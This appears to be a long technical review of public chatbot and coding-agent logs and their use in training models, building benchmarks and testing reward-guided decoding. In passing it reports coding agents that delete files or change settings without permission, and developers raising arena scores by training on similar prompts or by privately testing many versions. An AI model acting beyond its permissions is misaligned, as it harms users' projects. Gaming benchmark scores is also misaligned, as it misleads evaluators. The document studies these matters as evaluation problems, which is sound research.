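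Different models also received different prompts. The share of first messages flagged for harassment ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% depending on the model, although the users had not yet seen a reply. The range after a reply was narrower, from 0.34% to 2.26%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that most of the variation reflects who chose each model, not how the models behaved. Copied prompts exaggerate the gap, but it remains when they are removed. A comparison of controls on two models therefore needs the same prompts for both, because the prompts recorded with one may be more hostile.

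### Cleaning WildChat-4.8M

A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, extends the collection to July 2025. Its public version has 3,199,860 conversations, fewer than the 4.8 million in its name. The average conversation has only 1.6 turns, but the average user message has grown to almost 2,000 tokens.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) traces the automated requests in the later part of the release to people who used the free chatbots as an API. It defines a template as a 500-character opening shared by at least 100 conversations. The release contains 774 templates, which account for 39% of its conversations. The most common one appears 200,698 times and is an instruction to play a character called Zexy in a chat group for a game. Others are requests to return data in a fixed format or to decide whether a text is a job advertisement. Most of the top ten come in sudden bursts after September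 2024, but a template for writing image prompts also occurs often in the earlier data.

Hicke and Tomlinson cleaned the data in two steps. WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled form of their IP address, so they first targeted shared networks by removing any address linked to more than three countries, states or languages, or to more than 161 conversations. This removed 3,099 addresses, fewer than 0.2% of the total, but about a fifth of the conversations. They then applied their cutoff at September 2024. Removing the templates alone would have reduced the later spikes by more than half but still left an implausible number of users and conversations.

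The right method depends on what the tester wants to measure. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied how people's habits develop, so they needed returning users. They grouped 211,414 conversations from the first WildChat release, all of which opened with a request, by address. Their main analysis kept only addresses with at least ten conversations over at least 15 days, which left 2,032 users. This filter suits a study of habits, but a control tested on those users' prompts might work differently for people who try a chatbot once.

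WildChat's users remain atypical even after the data is cleaned. Hicke and Tomlinson compared them with users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Among people active on ten days or fewer, creative writing was the subject of 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot, and programming was the subject of 14.5% and 5.1%. Travel, shopping and home repairs were more common in Copilot. Hicke and Tomlinson also compared the overall mix of subjects using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The divergence from WildChat was 0.28 for Copilot's occasional users and 0.19 for its most active ones, so WildChat's users most resemble Copilot's heaviest users.

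However, Copilot belongs to a search engine, and at the start of the study about 62% of its conversations were simple factual lookups. The comparison shows that the two services had different users, but not which one was closer to general chatbot use. A tester with a particular audience in mind could choose WildChat conversations to match that audience's mix of subjects, though people in different datasets also phrase similar requests differently. Williams and colleagues got informative forecasts from WildChat despite its skew.

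### Failures that users don't mention

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, found that using complaints to identify conversations that need a better control would miss most of the failures in WildChat. They started with 478,498 English conversations from the first release, removed those in which the assistant refused at once and those labelled as adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify, and then drew 100,000 at random.

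Claude Opus 4.6 judged that something had gone wrong in 63% of the conversations. Of these failures, 79% were invisible, meaning the user gave no open sign of a problem. A further 12% were visible and 9% were mixed. In the most common kind of invisible failure, the user left the conversation. In other common kinds, the assistant gave a plausible answer to a question the user hadn't meant, or confidently gave a wrong answer that the user accepted.

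The conversations were labelled in two stages. Three models first marked each conversation for 63 possible signals, such as a user expressing frustration or an assistant acknowledging a correction. An annotating model then read a summary of those signals, but not the conversation, and decided whether there had been a failure. On a sample of 10,000 conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of labels with this method, compared with 86% when they read the conversations directly. Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean the labels were more accurate, because both models worked from the same summaries.

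The "invisible" category may also be too broad. In this sample, 63% of conversations had a single turn, so the user sent no later message that could contain a complaint. Someone who left because the answer was useless looks much like someone who left satisfied. Among conversations with several turns, the invisible share fell to 50%, which is still high enough that a tester who collects only conversations with complaints will miss many of the failures a control should prevent.

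When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 single-turn prompts to four models newer than those in the recorded conversations, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to less than 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible by their definition. A WildChat prompt that GPT-3.5 failed on may no longer be difficult, so it is worth checking that the model being tested still fails on it without the control method.

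### Consent, personal data and licences

WildChat's users had to agree to the collection and publication of their chats before they could start, while LMSYS-Chat-1M relied on its website's terms of use. Mireshghallah and colleagues criticise ShareGPT because its users made their conversations public but didn't agree to their use in a research dataset. Even a user's explicit consent doesn't cover other people, such as a colleague whose email the user pastes into the chat.

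The organisers tried to remove personal information. WildChat's team used Presidio, a rule-based tool that often misses information in unusual formats. Mireshghallah and colleagues checked a sample of the published data with a commercial Microsoft detector and found possible personal information in more than 70% of user queries. This figure overstates the problem, because many of the names belong to fictional characters and the detector sometimes mistook code for web addresses. But manual checks also turned up a real passport number and working credentials, such as access tokens for online services.

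Detectors can also miss private matters that involve no name or number. Mireshghallah and colleagues found descriptions of drug use, sexual preferences, family conflicts and visa applications. Personal details often appeared in ordinary tasks. They were in 48% of translation requests, presumably because people had pasted in a letter or document.

Testers may expose people further by quoting their conversations in a paper or sending them to an outside company's model for grading. Linking conversations by address adds to the risk, since details that are harmless on their own may identify someone when combined. LMSYS-Chat-1M carries less of this risk because it has no user identifiers, but without them researchers can't limit how many prompts come from one person.

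Licences determine whether others can repeat a test. WildChat uses ODC-By, which lets people share and adapt the data if they credit the source. LMSYS-Chat-1M's terms forbid redistribution. Zeng and colleagues therefore published their code and summary tables but not the messages, which they share on request with people who hold a licence for the dataset. A tester who builds a set of prefixes from LMSYS-Chat-1M could publish the conversation identifiers and let others extract the text from their own copies.

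### Newer logs

Yan and colleagues' ShareChat dataset has 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, from April 2023 to October 2025. The team searched the Internet Archive for links that users had made public and extracted the conversations from those pages. Unlike the older collections, ShareChat preserves features such as source citations and, for some platforms, the model's visible reasoning.

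ShareChat's conversations average 4.6 turns, which makes the dataset a better source of long histories than WildChat. But 102,740 of them come from ChatGPT and only 946 from Claude, so comparisons between platforms can rest on small samples. Yan and colleagues argue that these users behaved more naturally because they didn't know researchers would read their chats. That may be true, but the users decided afterwards which conversations to share, as ShareGPT's users did. OpenAI's classifier flagged 2.9% of their messages, less than half of WildChat's rate, perhaps because people seldom publish their most offensive chats.

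*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) uses both ShareChat and WildChat, and warns that any contrast between them mixes differences in collection method, location, model version and the form in which replies are preserved. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a browser plugin through which volunteers donate their chats, and a collection of more than 2.3 million conversations. That collection already includes WildChat, HH-RLHF and PRISM, so a tester who combines it with any of those datasets will count the same conversations twice.

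Public logs of people working with AI agents that edit files and run commands have also appeared in 2026. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had installed a logging tool and stored its records in public repositories. By September 2026 the dataset held more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million agent actions. Developers corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in about half of all turns, so the dataset contains plenty of open disagreement.

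The users in this dataset are early adopters of one tool, and some projects contribute far more sessions than others. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) started with an earlier release and kept English sessions in which Claude Code had written all the code. The logging tool's own repository would have supplied about 31% of a random sample. The researchers instead took one session from each repository in turn, up to four per repository, for a total of 100 sessions from 41 repositories.

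SWE-chat may also make agents look more successful than they are, because a session enters the dataset only if the developer saves its record along with the code. Baumann and colleagues used an LLM judge to score the recorded sessions, which averaged 73.2 out of 100 for success. They calculated that if 10% of all sessions had been abandoned and left out of the dataset, and each deserved a score of zero, the overall average would be 65.9. With 30% abandoned, it would be 51.2.

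Other researchers have looked for wider coverage. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 chat histories that developers had exported with another tool, SpecStory, and left in public repositories. *AgentLogs* (2026) has 635,886 sessions from 40,565 popular repositories. It records agents that run on GitHub's servers, so developers didn't have to install anything, but nearly all the sessions come from one product, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent.

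Coding sessions are harder to replay than chats because an agent's next action depends on the project's files and earlier command results. To replay an action, a tester has to restore the project to its state before that action or simulate it. But these logs include actions such as deleting files or changing settings without permission, which WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M don't include because their assistants could only write text.

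## Training and ranking instruction-following models on these conversations

Developers have used these datasets mainly to train and rank models. They can train a model to imitate the recorded replies, or to learn from choices between two replies or from users' reactions to a reply. To rank models on a benchmark, they need only the prompts. A model trained on these conversations may do unusually well when it is later tested on them.

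### Whole conversations to imitate

Vicuna, an open model from 2023, came from fine-tuning Meta's Llama on ShareGPT conversations. The recorded ChatGPT replies served as the answers to imitate. Zheng and colleagues tested whether parts of LMSYS-Chat-1M could do the same job. They trained one copy of Llama-2 7B on conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and another on conversations with open models that users had upvoted. They then compared the copies on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on which GPT-4 marks the answers out of 10:

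| Conversations used to train Llama-2 7B | Training tokens | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.95 |
| 39,000 upvoted, with open models | 19 million | 5.86 |
| 45,000 with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | 33 million | 6.03 |
| ShareGPT (Vicuna) | 370 million | 6.17 |

Zheng and colleagues attribute the lower score of the upvoted set to weaker answers from the open models. That is plausible, but the two sets also had different prompts, and one had 70% more text. The gap of 0.17 is also small for MT-Bench. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that MT-Bench could confidently separate only 22.6% of the pairs among 20 leading models. The clearest result is that training on any of the three datasets raised the score by about two points.

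Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on WildChat conversations collected up to July 2023, using Vicuna's training settings. Their model, WildLlama, scored 6.35 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.13 for Vicuna and 8.99 for GPT-4. WildLlama scored higher than Meta's own chat version of Llama-2 on the first question (6.80 to 6.41) but lower on the follow-up (5.90 to 6.12), despite being trained on real multi-turn conversations.

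These results date from 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT's replies were among the best available. Developers of open models now tend to keep the prompts and replace the replies. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on its open models, lists 302,406 WildChat prompts among the 2.15 million examples used to fine-tune its non-reasoning model, with GPT-4.1 answers replacing those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only 7,132 of the examples come from OpenAssistant. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) used a Qwen3 model to write new replies to LMSYS prompts and about 550,000 WildChat prompts.

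*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a recipe in which the model GLM-5 writes several replies to a prompt from WildChat or a similar source, and a reward model picks the best. GLM-5 then plays the user, for instance by challenging an assumption or asking for clarification. Some of the earlier assistant replies are deliberately mediocre, and Nemotron is trained only on the final reply, so that it learns to answer well after a poor start. A test of whether a control helps Nemotron recover from a bad turn would therefore use a model already trained to do so.

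### Choices between replies

Developers train a reward model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, so that its score, r, is higher for the preferred reply than for the rejected one. The usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which Chatbot Arena also uses to rank chatbots from visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, set out the formula. Each competitor i has a positive strength πᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

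P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

If a reply's strength is e raised to the power of its score, this probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. The loss for one pair is then

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If the preferred reply scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference of 1 means the model gives the preferred reply a 73% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the chance would be 27% and the loss 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, which raises the preferred reply's score relative to the rejected one's. The strength of this effect is proportional to the probability the model gave to the rejected reply winning, so it is 2.7 times as strong with the scores swapped. Mistaken labels, of which HH-RLHF has many, therefore have the strongest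 effect on pairs that the model would otherwise rank correctly.

Adding 10 to both replies' scores would leave the loss unchanged, so a reward of 3 has no fixed meaning. A reply that scores higher than a reply to a different prompt isn't necessarily better. Testers should compare rewards between replies to the same prompt.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes new replies to a set of prompts and the reward model scores them. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the assistant diverges from the model it was before this training, because the reward model becomes less reliable on replies unlike those it learned from.

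Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant on the pairs without a separate reward model. It replaces each reply's score with a measure of how much more likely the reply has become since training began:

r = β log(p_now / p_start).

Here p_now and p_start are the probabilities that the current and starting versions of the assistant give to the whole reply, and β is a constant the developer chooses. At the start, both scores are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the log-probability has risen by 4 for the preferred reply and fallen by 6 for the rejected one, the scores differ by 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1, and the loss is again 0.31.

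Preference pairs no longer have to come from people. For many of its pairs, *Olmo 3* labels a reply from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as preferred and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version as rejected. In an experiment on a 7B reasoning model with an average benchmark score of 70.3, further training to imitate the larger model's replies lowered the score to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The contrast with worse replies was still useful even though the preferred replies were no longer good enough to copy. At first, using better models to write both replies brought no gain, apparently because the replies were too similar.

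In pairs made this way, the preferred reply tends to be longer, since larger models write longer replies and LLM judges prefer them. The Olmo team limited the length difference between replies to 100 tokens in its chat and multi-turn pairs. A reward model trained without such a limit could favour long replies when selecting among replies.

RLHF is also still used. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a reward model that takes a conversation and two candidate replies, reasons about the replies' strengths and weaknesses, then scores and ranks them. Its training prompts come partly from a public dataset of Chatbot Arena comparisons. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia instead compares every new reply with a fixed one from another open model, Gemma 4, and averages the scores on several criteria.

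### Follow-up messages as feedback

Logs of real use seldom include a choice between two replies, but users sometimes thank the assistant or tell it to try again. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turned such reactions into preference data. GPT-4o labelled the user messages in 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations, using a list of nine signs of satisfaction, such as praise and gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as pointing out an error. About 12.8% of the conversations contained at least one sign, and signs of dissatisfaction outnumbered signs of satisfaction by more than three to one.

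Shi and colleagues built preference pairs from conversations in which a user was dissatisfied. The prompt was the conversation up to the disappointing reply, and that reply was the rejected one. GPT-4o summarised what the user seemed to want, such as shorter answers. It then wrote the preferred reply using a system prompt that contained this summary and an instruction to keep the reply safe. In a second version, the smaller model they wanted to train wrote both replies and was given the summary only for the preferred one. The final dataset has 20,281 examples.

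To check the labels, four annotators read 50 conversations with more than 500 messages in total, and at least two of them read each conversation. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.70 for satisfaction and 0.54 for dissatisfaction. GPT-4o agreed with the labels they settled on after discussion almost as closely, at 0.69 and 0.50. It found only 48.4% of the dissatisfaction cases, but was right in 83.3% of the cases it flagged as dissatisfaction, so the method is better at collecting examples of complaints than at estimating how often users complain.

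Half of the dissatisfaction labels were requests for revision, some of which may have come from users who were happy with a first draft and wanted to develop it. Other users revise by starting a new conversation. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) traced edited story requests in WildChat to the earlier prompts they came from, and 94.2% of these earlier prompts were in a different conversation. A method that looks for feedback only within a conversation will miss these revisions, as well as users who leave without giving feedback.

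Training on WildFeedback raised the scores of all three small models that Shi and colleagues tried. Phi 3's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, rose from 15.4% to 32.4% with the GPT-4o version of the data. Most of that gain probably came from learning from a stronger model, since Phi 3 also reached 30.5% after training on GPT-4o replies to prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset that doesn't use feedback from real users. When the small models wrote the training replies themselves, WildFeedback's advantage over UltraFeedback was larger for Qwen 2 (36.1% against 29.2%) but small for Phi 3 and Llama 3.

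Shi and colleagues also compared models on new users' conversations. Llama 3 trained on WildFeedback beat the version trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of comparisons and lost in 38.8%. Its win rate rose to 50.8% when the judge, GPT-4o, saw a summary of what the user wanted. The result without summaries is safer evidence, because GPT-4o had written both the summaries and the preferred replies in the training data, so it was not fully independent of the method.

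Replies to ordinary requests may now be too good for this kind of feedback to separate the best models. In the *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), six of seven recent models had estimated satisfaction rates between 94% and 99%.

### Prompts as benchmarks

Many logged prompts are too easy to show which of two good models is better, so benchmark designers select the hard ones. For Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues began with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. Li and colleagues discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities, along with topics that averaged fewer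 than five. They took two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics and made sure the final 500 contained no personal information or offensive content.

An LLM judge compares each new answer with one from a fixed baseline model twice, swapping their order the second time. To test whether the selection helped, Li and colleagues also applied it to WildChat and compared 250 selected prompts with 250 random ones. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes was 91.5% for the selected prompts and 45.5% for the random ones.

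Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) designed *WildBench* to keep the variety of real requests. They found that coding and debugging made up more than 57% of Arena-Hard. They started with WildChat and removed toxic and non-English conversations, those with more than five turns, and requests shorter than 10 tokens or longer than 3,000. They also removed near-duplicates and kept only the last conversation from each device. They then had three models rate the difficulty of the remaining tasks and dropped those that all three rated easy. They sampled from the rest to match WildChat's mix of task types, and human reviewers removed nonsensical requests, leaving 1,024 tasks.

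Each WildBench task has its own checklist for the judge. For an essay request, the judge might check whether the essay is the required length and includes the requested historical references. The judge can score a reply alone or compare it with another. In a comparison, a slight win counts as a tie if the winning reply is longer by more than a set number of characters.

Arena-Hard and WildBench both leave out much of what runtime controls are meant to handle. Arena-Hard would exclude the invented conversation about the brother who cancels dinner because it has two turns, and the opening message would also score poorly for technical accuracy and domain knowledge. WildBench could include that conversation, but neither benchmark keeps the abusive messages or requests for offensive content that a filter has to catch. The two benchmarks are more useful for checking side effects, such as whether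 steering against sycophancy makes a model worse at coding.

Researchers still use both benchmarks. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports results on WildBench and on the second version of Arena-Hard, which has 500 new hard prompts and, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, another 250 for creative writing. But *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that WildBench's checklists grade only the final reply, so a high score is weak evidence of how a model behaves over a whole conversation.

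LMArena, which now runs Chatbot Arena, describes a live alternative called Arena Expert in *Studying the Frontier*. Launched in November 2025, Arena Expert ranks models using only the hardest prompts from expert users. Other successors test agents. According to *K-Bench* (2026), RealClawBench rebuilds the working environment for 281 tasks from real coding sessions and checks the results with programs. The best of 14 models solved 65.8% of the tasks. This checking avoids the biases of an LLM judge, but it excludes tasks whose success a program can't verify. K-Bench keeps such tasks, taken from real requests to scientific agents, and uses LLM judges to score them.

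### When a model has trained on the test conversations

A public conversation can end up in both a model's training data and its test. The training sets of Olmo 3 and several Nemotron models include WildChat prompts, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI affects models' alignment, used the Olmo 3 mixture for its models. Testing any of these models on random WildChat prompts may therefore reuse prompts from their training data. Benchmark questions can also end up in conversation datasets, because people paste them into chatbots. Zheng and colleagues warn that LMSYS-Chat-1M may contain questions from MT-Bench, the test they used to compare models trained on it.

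Singh and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Cohere, measured how much training on data similar to a benchmark can raise a model's score. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7B model with the same settings and amount of training, but drew 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Chatbot Arena. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, using GPT-4o as the judge. The win rates were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, a relative increase of 112% from the first to the last. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, hardly changed, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

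Singh and colleagues treat this as a sign of overfitting to the arena. The experiment can't distinguish overfitting from a real improvement at answering open-ended requests, which MMLU doesn't measure. An experiment in *Olmo 3* suggests at least part of the gain could be real. Adding WildChat to a basic training mixture raised the score from 5.8 to 19.2 on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark with prompts from other datasets, while seven other additions left it between 4.9 and 6.8. Either way, a model's training mixture can change its score on a conversation benchmark more than many runtime controls would.

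Repeated prompts make direct overlap more likely. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Chatbot Arena had sent to Cohere's models. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% if near-duplicates are included. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) had already described removing about 8.6% of votes to reduce repetition, and asked users for fresh prompts to lower the risk of contamination.

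LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the 112% gain was measured on a fixed set of 500 prompts with an LLM judge, so it doesn't show what would happen in the live arena with human voters. This is a fair objection to applying the figure to the arena, but tests of runtime control also use a fixed set of recorded prompts and usually an LLM judge, so the objection does less to rule out a similar gain there.

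LMArena also argues that fresh votes soon remove the advantage of testing many versions privately and releasing the best, which it estimates at about 11 rating points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Under its later policy, if a developer tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena marks the score as provisional until it has 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes correct for a version's luck in the first round, but they can't cancel an advantage from training on similar prompts if visitors keep asking similar questions.

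Held-out prompts offer more protection. Zhao and colleagues kept 14,743 conversations out of the public WildChat release so that Lin and colleagues could draw WildBench's tasks from them. But the tasks have been public since 2024, and a user's earlier draft of a held-out request may still be in the released data. Dividing a dataset by conversation is therefore not enough, as the finding about edited story prompts shows. Testers should first group similar prompts, then keep each group on one side of the split. *Would this change your answer?* used a simple form of grouping to limit repetition, keeping at most five prompts with the same first 100 characters. This catches automated templates but would miss a request whose opening the user had reworded.

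If a model was trained on the test conversations, comparing it with and without a control removes part of the problem, since both conditions have the same training history. But a model that has learned a good answer to a prompt will rarely fail on it, so even a useful control has little to fix. The control could even appear harmful because it disrupts the learned answer. When comparing two controls, one that uses a reward model trained on the test conversations already has an advantage, and a judge trained on the same labels would increase it.

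Few public chat logs are recent enough to avoid these problems. WildChat-4.8M ends in July 2025 and ShareChat in October 2025, so developers could have used either to train the models they released in 2026. A tester can collect a few hundred new prompts on the same subjects and run the comparison on both the public and new prompts. If one control performs better only on the public prompts, contamination is a possible explanation, though the new prompts may also differ in difficulty. Checking how often the uncontrolled model fails on each set would help distinguish these explanations.

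## Comparing reward-guided decoding methods on crowdworker prompts

HH-RLHF is the usual test set for reward-guided decoding, the family of controls that use a reward model during generation. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, call the dataset the most commonly adopted benchmark for alignment. They released a fine-tuned language model and a reward model, and later teams tested their own methods with the same models, similar prompts and similar instructions to the judge. Together, these tests are probably the fullest comparison of runtime controls on one conversation dataset.

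### High reward, little departure from the base model

These methods share an aim. Replies should score highly with the reward model, but the guided model should stay close to the way the base model writes. Let π(y) be the probability that the guided model gives a reply y to some prompt, and π_base(y) the probability under the base model. The aim is then to choose π to maximise

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base).

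The first term is the average reward of replies drawn from π. The second is a penalty for departing from the base model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y) / π_base(y)) over the same replies. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized.

The best possible π has a simple form:

π*(y) = π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

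Z is the sum of π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for r(y) gives β log(π*(y) / π_base(y)) + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective gives β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π and a KL divergence is never negative, so π = π* maximizes the objective.

Suppose the base model had only two replies to the woman whose brother cancels dinner. With probability 0.9 it agrees that he doesn't care about her, for a reward of 1, and with probability 0.1 it suggests talking to him, for a reward of 3. With β = 1, the two weights are 0.9 × e¹ = 2.45 and 0.1 × e³ = 2.01, so the better reply's probability rises from 10% to 45%. A β of 0.5 raises it to 86%, and a β of 2 only to 23%. Adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change the probabilities, because the extra factor also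 appears in Z and cancels.

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁷⁷ sequences of 128 tokens. The methods differ mainly in how they work around this.

### From whole replies to single tokens

Best-of-N replaces the sum with a sample of N complete replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the two-reply example, it picks the better reply if the sample contains it at least once, which has probability 1 − 0.9ᴺ, or 34% for N = 4 and 81% for N = 16. A larger N therefore has much the same effect as a smaller β. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models...* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that best-of-N asymptotically optimises the objective above. The method's drawback is that it generates N replies and discards all but one.

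ARGS writes a single reply and consults the reward model at every token. The base model proposes its k most probable next tokens. The reward model scores the text so far with each candidate added, and each candidate v gets a combined score:

s(v) = LM(v | text so far) + w · r(text so far + v).

LM is the base model's output for the token and w is a weight. The software adds the token with the highest combined score and repeats the process. The logarithm of π* has the same form, with 1/β in place of w. But the reward model was trained on complete replies, and ARGS uses it to score fragments. A fragment such as "I can see why that hurts, and" might lead to good advice or to flattery, and the reward model was not trained to predict which is more likely.

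Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, introduced CARDS, which builds a reply from segments longer than a token. The base model generates text until its uncertainty about the next token is high, which often happens at the start of a new phrase. The reward model then scores the reply up to that point. If the score r reaches a threshold τ, CARDS keeps the segment. Otherwise it keeps the segment with probability exp((r − τ)/β), and the base model generates a replacement if the segment is rejected. With the paper's β of 0.7, a segment that falls short by 0.7 is kept 37% of the time, and one that falls short by 1.4 is kept 14% of the time. The threshold rises during the reply towards a target the developer sets. On HH-RLHF, the scores of unfinished replies predicted the final score better when segments were cut at points of uncertainty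 than at fixed lengths.

GenARM changes the reward model instead. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, train a second language model, π_r, and define the reward of a reply as the sum of the log-probabilities that π_r gives to its tokens. They train it on pairs of complete replies, as developers train ordinary reward models, so that the preferred reply gets the larger sum. Because the reward is a sum over tokens, every token has a reward of its own. Decoding then multiplies two probabilities:

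P(next token) ∝ π_base(token) · π_r(token)^(1/β).

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the reward model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, and β is 1. Multiplying each token's two probabilities gives 0.12 and 0.32, and dividing these by their sum, 0.44, gives final probabilities of about 0.27 and 0.73. Raising β to 2 weakens the guidance and gives 0.43 and 0.57, while lowering it to 0.5 strengthens the guidance and gives 0.09 and 0.91.

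Xu and colleagues prove that any reward function can be turned into a log-probability by subtracting a suitable constant for each prompt, which changes neither the preferences nor π*. However, the proof concerns complete replies. GenARM makes the probabilities add up to 1 at each token, whereas the formula for π* does so once, over whole replies, so the two generally give different distributions. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the shortcut works well in practice.

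Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMdoctor*, keep a similar decoding rule but train the guiding model, the "doctor", on different rewards. They instruct the base model in two ways: to be helpful and thorough, and to play a lazy assistant that loses points for helping. They compare the probabilities that the two versions assign to each token in replies from the preference data. Tokens on which the versions differ strongly receive a positive reward in preferred replies and a negative reward in rejected ones, and all other tokens receive zero. The doctor's training objective is meant to keep several good continuations probable rather than only the best one. Shen and colleagues also prove that very strong guidance makes the decoder pick the token the guiding model ranks highest at every step, so a small guiding model can limit a large base model's performance.

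### Head-to-head results

Khanov and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from 2023, on the preferred replies in HH-RLHF. They drew 300 test prompts at random, limited replies to 128 tokens and had GPT-4 score pairs of replies from 1 to 10. ARGS won or tied 64.3% of comparisons with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. It won or tied 54.3% of comparisons with top-k sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens.

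The second result, a win-or-tie rate of 54.3%, shows almost no advantage. A win-or-tie rate counts every tie as a success, so two equally good methods would both score above 50%. In Xu and colleagues' later tests, GPT-4 judged 5% to 8% of comparisons to be ties. If 8% were ties here, the 54.3% rate would mean 46.3% wins and 45.7% losses.

Greedy decoding was easier to beat, partly because this base model often fails to answer, so a method can win many comparisons here just by making it attempt an answer. Its reply to a prompt about setting up a Christmas light show contained the same question about strings of lights three times, and its reply to one about materials for winter gloves was that it wasn't sure it understood. These replies resemble the failed answers that Chehbouni and colleagues found among HH-RLHF's "chosen" replies, which Khanov and colleagues had used to train the model.

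Xu and colleagues used the same fine-tuned model, 300 HH-RLHF prompts and GPT-4 as the judge, but counted each tie as half a win, so that equal methods score 50%. GenARM scored 69.4% against ARGS, 69.2% against Transfer-Q and 57.3% against CARDS. Transfer-Q extends each candidate token by 20 tokens before the reward model scores it. Shen and colleagues used the same base model and number of prompts, but GPT-4o was the judge. LLMdoctor scored 62.1% against GenARM and 76.0% against ARGS.

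Both teams also compared the methods with a version of the base model that they had trained with DPO on HH-RLHF:

| Method compared with DPO | Xu and colleagues (GPT-4) | Shen and colleagues (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 26.9% | 26.2% |
| Transfer-Q | 33.7% | 33.4% |
| CARDS | 41.9% | 41.6% |
| GenARM | 51.4% | 52.3% |
| LLMdoctor | – | 61.0% |

With 300 prompts, the standard error of these scores is close to 3 percentage points, so GenARM is level with DPO, while ARGS is clearly worse. Xu and colleagues report margins of 0.4 points or less, which are too small to include the uncertainty from the choice of prompts and probably reflect variation between repeated runs on the same prompts.

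The two columns agree more closely than expected for independent samples of 300 prompts, especially given that the judges were different. Shared prompts could explain some of the agreement. Either way, the second column is weaker evidence than a fully independent replication.

The ranking of best-of-N, the simplest method, is the least settled. Khanov and colleagues didn't test it, and Xu and colleagues tested it only on AlpacaEval 2. Shen and colleagues tested best-of-16 under the name "naive rejection sampling", which generates 16 replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. LLMdoctor scored 82.3% against it and 76.0% against ARGS, which suggests that best-of-16 is weaker than ARGS. But Li and colleagues, using the same base model, found almost no difference between best-of-N and ARGS, with average GPT-4 ratings of 5.80 and 5.82 out of 10.

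### Scoring a method with its own reward model

The main result in *ARGS* is a 19.56% increase in average reward over greedy decoding. Khanov and colleagues state that they computed this reward with the same reward model that guided ARGS. They also chose w and k to maximise average reward on separate validation prompts.

The percentage gain in average reward has no meaning, because rewards have no fixed zero point. In the full results, the average rises from 5.73 to 6.87, a gain of about 20%, but adding 10 to every score would reduce that to about 7%.

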